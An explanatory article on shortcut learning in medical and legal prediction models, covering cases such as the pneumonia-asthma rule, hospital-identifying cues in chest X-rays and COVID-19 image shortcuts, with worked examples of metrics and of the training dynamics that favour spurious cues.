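# Shortcut learning from spurious cues in clinical and legal decision-support models

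## What shortcut learning is, and what clinical and legal decision-support models do

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model learns to predict an answer from features that merely accompanied it in the training data, rather than from evidence that bears on it. The model scores well on test data that resemble its training data, but fails when those features no longer accompany the answer. This matters for decision-support models, whose output (a diagnosis, a risk score, a predicted outcome) informs a person's or institution's decision.

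The best-known medical example comes from a multi-institution project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers decided against using them on patients. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recounted in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), a less accurate system that produced readable if-then rules had learned the strange rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, so the neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern.

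Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. But Caruana recalled in an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) added in a keynote that asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner. This explanation is very plausible, but it rests on the doctors' judgement, since none of the 46 features in the 2015 dataset records what treatment a patient received. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent asthmatic patients home as low-risk, without the care that had lowered their risk.

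The project went ahead with logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the asthma weight and change it. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate, plottable risk curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features. Trained and tested on 14,199 patients, it learned the asthma pattern again. It also learned two patterns that the earlier project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to protect patients.

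The pattern persists with better algorithms. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) found that in pneumonia data from 1989, a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds, in every type of model fitted. It found similar reversals in intensive-care records spanning three decades at one hospital. Patients with extremely high blood sodium had a lower risk of death than patients with mildly raised sodium. In this case the treatment was recorded, and doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients above the threshold.

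### Cues, shortcuts and shifts

A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, such as a diagnosis, a re-arrest or a claim won. A cue is any feature of the input that the model can use to predict the label. Some cues are genuine signs, which are related to the label for medical or legal reasons and should remain so in new places. Fluid in the lungs, for example, is a genuine sign of pneumonia. A spurious cue, such as a hospital's own marker on its X-rays, is correlated with the label in the training data but has no medical or legal bearing on it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue.

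The idea predates computers. In Berlin in 1904, a horse named Hans was answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, and a commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In *Clever Hans*, he reported that the horse correctly tapped out numbers shown on cards in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% when nobody present did. In tests with large blinders, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Questioners were unknowingly jerking their heads slightly upward when the taps reached the right number.

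Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a similar case in an image classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs in a widely used collection had a source tag in the corner, and the classifier used the tag to identify horses. Removing the tag weakened the prediction "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. To establish reliance, the actual use of a cue, someone must change the cue and see the output change. A neural network that also scored very well on the same collection relied on the horse and rider, so the test scores did not reveal that the other classifier was using the tag.

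*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the current definition of shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. In a toy example, the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have separated the classes by shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but performed no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

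Ordinary testing misses shortcut learning because researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, which then share the same correlations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes how, in current practice, average accuracy stays high throughout model selection and evaluation and overstates how well the model will generalise. An external test, which uses data from a place or period that supplied no training data, can expose a shortcut only if the cue relates differently to the outcome there. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues of papers published between 2010 and 2024, concluded that most machine-learning studies in the field neither reported nor tested for shortcut learning.

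Spurious correlations come either from the world or from how the data were collected. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates both with a model that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear against water more often in the world, and that correlation is spurious only because the task is to judge the bird. If a photographer's signature appears only on waterbird pictures, that correlation comes from how the pictures were collected. A larger and better-drawn sample would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water.

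Distribution shift turns a shortcut into an error. It is a change between training and use in how common cues and labels are or how they occur together. In an extreme form, the correlation between cue and label reverses, an example Müller and Berens (2026) use in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. A milder form is a change in the base rate, which is how common the predicted outcome is in a given population. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, trace the problem in medicine to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease and it failed on data from elsewhere.

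Leakage is a separate fault, in which the input includes information that would not be available when someone needs the prediction. For example, a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might be trained on records that include the antibiotics doctors ordered once they suspected sepsis. These orders do correlate with the disease, but they come too late to be useful for a warning. Testing the model at a second hospital that keeps its records the same way will reproduce the inflated score. A legal model that "predicts" the verdict from the finished judgment has the same defect.

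Lasko and colleagues object to treating shortcuts as cheating, because an algorithm cannot distinguish a pattern of disease from a pattern of hospital routine, and radiologists themselves want to know who ordered a film and why. They seem right that the algorithm is not to blame. But shortcuts are still a practical problem, because routines differ between hospitals and a fixed model cannot learn a new one the way a radiologist who changes jobs can.

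### A wrong cue or a wrong target

Asthma is not a spurious cue, because it is medically relevant to pneumonia and a doctor would want a model to use it. The problem is the label, which recorded whether patients died *given the care the hospital provided*, while the aim was to predict whether they would die if sent home. This mismatch made asthma look like a sign of lower risk.

Lasko and colleagues make this criticism of the 2015 paper. The researchers who built the original model in 1997 stated that they were assuming the two questions would have similar answers for low-risk patients. That assumption failed for asthmatics, and Lasko and colleagues argue that the 2015 repair changed the asthma term by hand without identifying the problem. Caruana's later position is close to theirs. In his slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), he called the unrepaired model correct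 for an insurer, who only needs to know how many patients will die under usual care, but said it needed repair before anyone used it to choose treatment. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) calls what such a model estimates risk "under current care".

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. To address a spurious cue, developers can remove it, balance the data so that it no longer predicts the label, or test the model at another hospital. None of this works well for asthma. Deleting the asthma column would give asthmatics the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients, which is still too low if the doctors are right, and related features such as wheezing would preserve part of the old pattern. The rule would probably hold up at other hospitals, since they also treat asthmatics aggressively. Fixing the problem requires a different label, or an estimate of what would happen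 under different treatment, and the data for that barely exist because nobody can ethically send asthmatics home at random. Setting the weight by hand is a defensible stopgap, although doctors know that asthma should raise the predicted risk but have little idea by how much.

A model trained to predict the wrong target can be deployed without any drop in its measured performance. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves a harsh therapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours and gain nothing from the therapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours would benefit from it but don't receive it, and they die early, as the model predicted. The model separates long from short survivors well both before and after the centre adopts it, so a hospital that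 monitored only that would not notice the problem.

Labels can be inaccurate in other ways too. Police make more arrests in poorer neighbourhoods, and some patients get worse care and so fewer diagnoses. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives both as examples of bias that a model will reproduce if it is trained on the resulting records. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) studies data in which everyone who was never tested counts as healthy, so any bias in who gets tested becomes bias in who appears ill. Developers have also used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for illness.

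### What the models take in and put out

Five kinds of model come up repeatedly in research on clinical and legal shortcuts.

| Kind of model | Input | Output | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical image classifier | An X-ray, a scan or a photograph of skin | A probability for each possible finding | A diagnosis from a specialist's report or a laboratory |
| Risk score from patient records | Age, vital signs, test results, past illnesses | A probability of death, readmission or a complication | What the hospital recorded afterwards |
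| Medical language model | Clinical notes or a question in ordinary words | A diagnosis, an answer or advice, as text | The next word of a text, then answers that people wrote or rated |
| Court risk score | Age, criminal record, sometimes interview answers | A number or risk band for re-arrest or a missed hearing | A recorded re-arrest or missed hearing |
| Legal outcome predictor | The facts, the claims or the text of a case | A predicted result, such as a claim won | The court's recorded decision |

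How much of a model a person can check depends on the size of its input. Caruana and colleagues could plot every term of their pneumonia model. Their second model, which predicted readmission within 30 days, had 3,956 features per patient, so they examined the leading terms for three patients instead. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, which nobody can review one by one with a doctor.

### How to read the measures

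AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the ill patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of an ill patient with a healthy one, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 2015 pneumonia model reached 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma rule did not lower that figure, because ranking asthmatics low was correct among patients who had received the usual care.

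To act on a score, someone has to pick a threshold, and the resulting decisions can be wrong in two ways. Suppose 10 of 100 patients are ill, and a model flags 8 of the ill and 18 of the healthy. It misses 2 of the 10 ill patients, a false negative rate of 20%, and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 healthy ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Of the 26 flagged patients, 8 are ill. If only 10 in 1,000 patients were ill, the same error rates would produce 206 flagged patients, of whom 8 would be ill. The proportion of flagged patients who are ill therefore depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of all patients who are ill. A fairness gap is a difference in an error rate between two populations, such as different rates of missed disease in older and younger patients.

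A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If it gives 100 patients a 10% risk of death, about 10 of them should die; if 20 die, it has underestimated their risk. A well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. In the pneumonia data, 10.86% of patients died, so a model that assigned every patient a risk of 10.86% would be perfectly calibrated overall but have an AUC of 0.5.

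Macro-F1 is common in work on legal texts, where one outcome often dominates. For each outcome, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are correct, and recall is the share of cases with that outcome that the model identifies. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the outcomes. Suppose 90 of 100 claimants lose and a model predicts "lost" every time. Its accuracy is 90%, but its macro-F1 is about 0.47, the average of 0.95 for lost claims and zero for won ones.

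Worst-group accuracy, the measure aimed most directly at shortcuts, is a model's accuracy in the group where it does worst. A group is one combination of label and cue. For example, a marker might appear on 90 of 100 X-rays of ill patients and 10 of 100 X-rays of healthy patients. Such training data are skewed, meaning that the cue is much more common with one label than with the other. A model that ignores the lungs and labels every marked image ill and every unmarked image healthy is right 180 times out of 200, and its accuracy and AUC are both 0.90. It is wrong about every ill patient without a marker and every healthy patient with one, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Worst-group accuracy can be calculated only if someone has already suspected the marker and recorded which images carry it.

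## How a model comes to prefer the wrong cue

In many training sets, the spurious cue is the better predictor. Suppose a developer has images of 1,000 patients, half of them ill. A marker appears on the images of 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the well ones, while a genuine sign of the disease appears in 80% of the ill and 20% of the well. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the marker and the sign occur independently.

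The best predictor weighs each finding by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the finding is among the ill than among the well. For the marker this is 0.9/0.1 = 9 when it is present and 1/9 when it is absent. For the sign it is 4 or 1/4. Since half the patients are ill, the odds start out even, and the log-odds of illness are just the sum of two terms:

log-odds = ±ln 9 ± ln 4 = ±2.20 ± 1.39

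Each term is positive if the finding is present and negative if it is absent.

| Marker | Sign | Ill patients | Well patients | Log-odds of illness | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 360 | 10 | +3.58 | Ill |
| Yes | No | 90 | 40 | +0.81 | Ill |
| No | Yes | 40 | 90 | −0.81 | Well |
| No | No | 10 | 360 | −3.58 | Well |

The marker's term is larger, so the prediction follows the marker whenever the two conflict. The predictor is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients, while a rule that used only the sign would be right for 800. The sign changes only the confidence of the prediction. A marked patient has a 97% chance of being ill if the sign is present and a 69% chance if it is absent. The predictor misses all 50 ill patients who have no marker, even though 40 of them have the sign.

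At a hospital that marks images at random, the same predictor scores 50%. Where the correlation reverses, it scores 10%. The sign alone would score 80% in both places. (Reweighting the same 1,000 patients can remove the marker's advantage, as a later section shows.)

Real networks behave somewhat like this. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) selected brain scans so that a person's sex and the study that supplied the scan each correctly predicted whether the person was in the younger or older age group in 90% of training cases. A standard network trained on these scans identified the age group with 96.3% accuracy on scans with the same correlations, 70.2% on balanced scans and 27.2% on scans with the correlations reversed. For detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with sex and age as the cues, the corresponding figures were 82.6%, 64.0% and 42.6%. After the reversal,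 both networks did worse than chance but better than a rule using only the spurious cues would have, so they had learned some genuine evidence.

Whether a model prefers the wrong cue depends heavily on how strongly that cue correlates with the label. In the worked example, the model prefers the marker only if it matches the disease more than 80% of the time, which is the sign's accuracy. Müller and Berens varied the correlation in a digit-recognition task where the cue was the thickness of the pen stroke. Methods for suppressing the cue gave almost no improvement until it matched the label in more than 85% of training images. At 98%, the best of them raised the AUC on data with the correlation reversed by 25 to 30 points.

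### Why training strengthens the preference

So far the model has only done what is best for average accuracy. Training can push a network further towards the cue than that.

One reason is the average itself. Training usually minimises the mean loss, a measure of error, over all examples. Sorted by group, that mean is

L = Σ (n_g / n) × L_g

where n_g is the number of examples in group g, L_g is the mean loss in that group and n is the total. Ill patients without a marker make up 5% of the worked example, so they carry 5% of the weight. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) includes an experiment with 162,000 photographs of celebrities, in which a network had to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men made up 0.85% of the photographs. The network's average accuracy was 94.61%, but in its worst group it was 40.35%. If blond men are equally rare in the test data, getting 60% of them wrong costs about half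 a percentage point of average accuracy.

Networks also tend to learn easy features first, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured the simplicity of a feature by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs in order to use it. They analysed a network with k hidden units and d inputs. Two of the inputs each predicted the label perfectly, but one needed a single threshold and the other needed two. They proved that after training the weights satisfy

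|w_simple| ≈ 2/√k and |w_complex| = O(1 / (√(dk) × log d))

so the simple input's weight is larger by a factor of roughly √d, and the network barely uses the other input.

Their main experiment used images that stacked a handwritten digit with a vehicle, pairing a 0 with a car in one class and a 1 with a truck in the other. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Swapping in random vehicles left their accuracy essentially unchanged, but swapping in random digits reduced it to chance. Yet one of those networks reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone. In another test, on synthetic data, the simple feature was only 95% accurate and every complex feature was 100% accurate. The networks still used the simple feature and stayed at about 95%.

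The claim that networks ignore the harder feature now looks too strong. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digit-and-vehicle task, treated a network's top-ranked spectral components as its most important features, and found that networks generally do not ignore the vehicles. Both results could be right if the networks encode the vehicles without relying on them. It is also unclear how far the idea carries over to hospital data, since nobody can readily count the straight pieces needed to recognise pneumonia. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) pointed out that earlier work had relied on semi-synthetic datasets because nobody had a general definition of a "feature".

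In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a label that depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input, the cue, matches the label except in a fraction λ of cases. They proved that a small network learns the cue first, exponentially fast, and that the cue then hinders learning of the real rule. If λ shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% where the cue matches the label and 0% where it does not, even with enough data to learn the rule if the cue were absent. The theorem does not cover a fixed share of exceptions, such as the 10% in the worked example. For that case, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule but also retains the cue.

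Why would one feature hold back another? For a single patient, the usual loss is log(1 + exp(−y × f)), where y is +1 for ill and −1 for well and f is the model's score. The size of its gradient with respect to f is

1 / (1 + exp(y × f))

which is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. Once a cue has made that probability small, the patient contributes little to further learning.

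We can calculate the size of the effect for the 1,000 patients by coding the marker and the sign as +1 when present and −1 when absent. Before training, the model gives everyone a 50% chance of illness, and the average gradient on the sign's weight is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.30. Once the model has fitted the marker alone, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.1 for the 900 patients whose marker matches their label and 0.9 for the other 100, an average of 0.18. The gradient on the sign's weight falls to 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.108, about a third of what it was. Because the gradient is still above zero, a simple model would eventually learn the sign. If the marker matched every label, the gradient would keep shrinking towards zero.

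*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for this. *Gradient Starvation* made it formal: feature i starves feature j if strengthening i lowers the trained network's response to j, or

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

where s_i is the strength of feature i and z_j* is the final response to feature j. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified, linear model of a network when two coupled features differ in strength. Its experiment used coloured digits, with low digits as one class and high digits as the other. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images and 10% of test images. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy in training and 23.7% in the test, while a network that saw the same digits in grey reached 73.0%. A penalty designed to stop strong features starving weak ones brought the test figure to 68.4%, although the researchers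 tuned every method on the test data. The experiment also mixes two effects. Because 25% of the labels were wrong, digit shape could be right at most 75% of the time, so colour really was the better predictor in training.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, separated the two. They generated 1,000 training examples with 300 inputs. One input was equal to the label. Another, the cue, matched it 90% of the time but was ten times larger, and the rest were noise. Nothing could be gained by using the cue, yet a plain linear model scored 100% in training and under 40% after the researchers reversed the correlation. On data like these, gradient descent heads towards the "maximum-margin" solution:

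minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i × (w · x_i) ≥ 1 for every example i

A weight of 0.1 on the large cue affects the output as much as a weight of 1 on the genuine input, but it adds only 0.01 to ‖w‖² instead of 1. The model therefore uses the cue for most examples and fits the hundred or so exceptions by memorising their noise. The size of a cue seems to matter in images too. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that networks trained on coloured digits first learned whatever varied most across the raw data, which was the colour.

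### Models that tie on the ordinary test

In the worked example, a rule based on the marker scores 90% on the ordinary test, and a rule based on the sign scores 80%. If the sign, like the marker, appeared in 90% of ill patients and 10% of well patients, both rules would score 90%, and the test would give no basis for choosing between them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which of these models a developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that set the starting weights.

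Researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. In a second case, the researchers used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Fifteen networks had nearly equal scores on the ordinary test. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and deleted blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the networks' performance fell by different amounts. Two networks that differed only in their random numbers changed their decisions mostly at different points in different patients' records. A network trained without the time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test, so relying on the time of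 day had not improved the scores there.

The evidence on skin disease in the same paper is weaker. Accuracy for particular skin types varied among ten copies of a model, but chance could explain the variation for most types.

These results are from 2020, but the problem remains. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) describes the same run-to-run variation in medical imaging and raises the question of what a significant difference between two models means if two runs of one model can differ significantly.

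If the genuine sign predicts as well as the marker, a developer can require a model to use the sign without losing ordinary accuracy. In the original example, where the marker predicts better, that requirement lowers accuracy by ten points.

### Where the correlation comes from

Three causal patterns produce most of the correlations that matter here. An arrow means "affects".

| Pattern | Diagram | When the correlation breaks |
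|---|---|---|
| Common cause | marker ← hospital → share of patients who are ill | The model moves to another hospital |
| Selection into the data | disease → inclusion in the dataset ← scanner | The model sees patients nobody selected |
| Treatment or testing that follows the diagnosis | disease → doctor's judgement → ink, drug or test in the record | The model runs before the doctor has judged |

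A common cause, such as the hospital, can produce exactly the data for the 1,000 patients. Suppose one hospital marks every image and 450 of its 500 patients are ill, while another marks no images and 50 of its 500 patients are ill. In the pooled data, the marker appears on the images of 90% of ill patients and 10% of well patients. Within either hospital, the marker does not help identify who is ill, because every image has it or none does.

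The way training data are selected can link a disease to a cue even if the two are unrelated in the wider world. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such a link in breast MRI data. They took images with tumours only from scanners of one magnetic field strength and images without tumours only from scanners of another. Two standard networks trained on these images reached 99% accuracy on validation data selected in the same way, but 52% and 55% on randomly chosen patients. Networks trained on randomly chosen patients scored 77% to 82%. People cannot see the difference between the two kinds of scan. When the researchers tied ethnicity to the label just as completely, accuracy on the random patients was still 71% to 72%, so a perfect correlation reduces accuracy much less if the cue is hard to read from the image.

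D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects the doctors' judgement, and they may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the best predictor on those data has to use the ink. But a model meant to help with that judgement will be used on lesions that nobody has marked yet. In the pneumonia data, by contrast, treatment changed the label by keeping asthmatics alive.

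### When using every cue is right

A predictor that uses every available cue, including a shortcut, has the lowest possible expected error if the cue keeps its relation to the label wherever the model is used, the cue is available when someone needs the prediction, and average error is what matters. Under these conditions, removing a cue can only make the error worse. Gradient starvation can even help, because a network that ignores weaker features has less opportunity to overfit. But the condition that average error is what matters is hard to accept in medicine, given the 50 ill patients whom the marker rule misses.

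The defence also applies only to the *best* predictor, which training may not produce. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, the trained model used the cue even though the best predictor did not.

More data helps in some cases. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as choosing the model with the smallest total cost

L(p) + N × D(p)

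where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe model p, N is the number of training examples and D(p) is the number of extra bits per example caused by the model's imperfect predictions. A complex genuine rule beats a simple shortcut once

N > (L_genuine − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_genuine)

If the genuine rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per patient, the learner switches to it at 10,000 patients. But this formula applies only when the genuine rule predicts better. In the worked example the marker predicts better, so a million more patients from the same hospitals would not make the learner switch. Marty and colleagues also found that, with enough data, a learner can adopt complicated cues that reveal where an example came from, and these may fail somewhere new. Networks trained on a version of the coloured digits followed the predicted sequence.

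Whether to use the marker is then partly a bet. If the correlation has probability p of reversing at the next hospital and otherwise stays the same, the marker rule's expected accuracy is (90 − 80p)%, while the sign's stays at 80%. The marker is the better choice only if p is below one in eight. The training data contain no estimate of p, and theorems covered later show what nobody can learn without such extra information.

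## Cues left by equipment, hospitals and treatment

Cues from a scanner or a hospital's routines often stop being predictive at other hospitals, so an external test is likely to expose them. Cues from treatment are harder to catch this way because doctors in most places treat a disease in similar ways.

### Hospitals that a network can recognise

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The label "pneumonia" applied to 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

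Even at the two training hospitals, 0.931 was a flattering figure. The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled figure is higher because AUC compares ill patients with well ones, and in most of the pooled pairs the ill patient came from Mount Sinai and the well one from NIH. Knowing the hospital is enough to rank such a pair correctly. If a rule scores every patient by hospital and ignores the image, and ties count as half, its AUC is

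(share of pneumonia images from Mount Sinai + share of other images from NIH) / 2

These shares were about 91% and 80% in the two full collections, which gives 0.86. The researchers measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test images.

A second network, trained to identify the hospital each image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right were a strong cue, but the network could also identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, it could do so with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 regions, on average, so cropping out the tokens would have done little to hide the hospital.

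So far this shows only encoding, since a network can recognise a hospital without using that information to diagnose pneumonia. To test for reliance, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
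|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the pneumonia rates at the training hospitals became more unequal, the networks did better at those hospitals and worse in Indiana. This is good evidence that they relied on which hospital an image came from. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there had the pneumonia label, but the improvement at the training hospitals is clear.

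Part of the difference between the hospitals came from the labels. The software used on Mount Sinai's reports labelled an image positive when a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two collections used stricter rules. Recognising that an image came from Mount Sinai could therefore improve a network's predictions, both because the labelling was looser and because the hospital's patients were sicker.

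The same problem can still arise when a model is trained at one hospital. A network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai was taken in an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and 41.1% of the ward patients had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images by hand.

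*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019), by some of the same researchers, describes a more extreme case in hip X-rays. Networks trained on 17,587 images had an AUC of 0.78 for predicting fracture, 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. When the researchers chose test patients so that those with and without fractures were alike in traits such as age and sex, the AUC for fracture fell to 0.67. When the two groups were also alike in hospital factors such as the scanner, it fell to 0.52, about what guessing would give. Although hip fractures are visible on X-rays, the network had apparently learned little beyond who gets them and how hospitals handle them.

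### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this practice with 408 positive images from an online COVID-19 collection and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Much of the online collection was cropped from figures in scientific papers. They also built a dataset they expected to be less prone to this problem, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain.

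DeGrave and colleagues reported that networks trained on either dataset had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other. The networks lost roughly half or more of their advantage over chance. Simpler networks did no better. The drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs do not fully explain it.

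To check what the networks were using, the researchers swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%, while the positive image's fell only to 99%. The researchers also swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, and almost none of those swaps had as large an effect. These numbers describe a single pair of images. The researchers found a second cue in how patients were positioned, as moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

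The positioning cue differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network could rely on it at new hospitals and still score well. A good external score is therefore reassuring only if the new data lack the cue. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, but this is an estimate, because they did not measure how much the shared cues contributed.

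Removing markers and text leaves subtler cues behind. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied two of these, contrast and sharpness, in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. Both vary with the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's image processing. They trained networks to recognise only these two properties, using X-rays of people with no disease. In COVIDx, a popular public dataset, the networks separated COVID-19 patients from others with AUCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. In three datasets that medical professionals had assembled, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

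The researchers then compared two COVID-19 models:

| Training data | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC on three external datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The Henry Ford images of patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals over the same months. Someone choosing between the models by each model's score on its own test data would have picked the one that was nearly useless elsewhere.

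### Beer, beans and knees

A network can score above chance even when the label has no medical connection to the image. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays from a large US arthritis study to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The AUCs were 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

According to ZME Science, the networks that predicted bean and beer consumption from knee X-rays could also identify the clinic that took the X-ray with 98.2% accuracy and the patient's sex with 98.7% accuracy. Diet plausibly varies with both, so some of the signal may come from the patient's body rather than the equipment. The predictions are still not evidence that beans or beer affect the knee.

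The researchers tried to remove such cues and had little success. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Hill said that a model prevented from learning one cue would learn another it had previously ignored. The networks could also learn the year a clinic took an X-ray. Such cues are a particular problem for researchers who use networks to discover new signs of disease, because a surprising prediction may reflect only where and when a clinic took the image.

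### Differences between machines of the same model

Machines of the same model can leave different cues in their images, so hospitals may not avoid equipment cues by buying identical ones. Photoacoustic scanners, for example, send laser pulses into the body and record the sound waves that the tissue gives off. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four scanners of the same model and found differences in sensor noise, laser energy and the membrane that touches the skin. One scanner had broken sensors that left streaks in its images.

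The researchers then used images of the calves of 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. Each person's images came from one of two scanners. Even after a five-step correction that removed most of the visible differences, a network could identify the scanner with an AUC of 1.0. The AUC was still 0.98 when the network was given only a 3 by 3 millimetre patch with all the laser wavelengths. The AUC for diagnosing the disease was much lower, at about 0.77.

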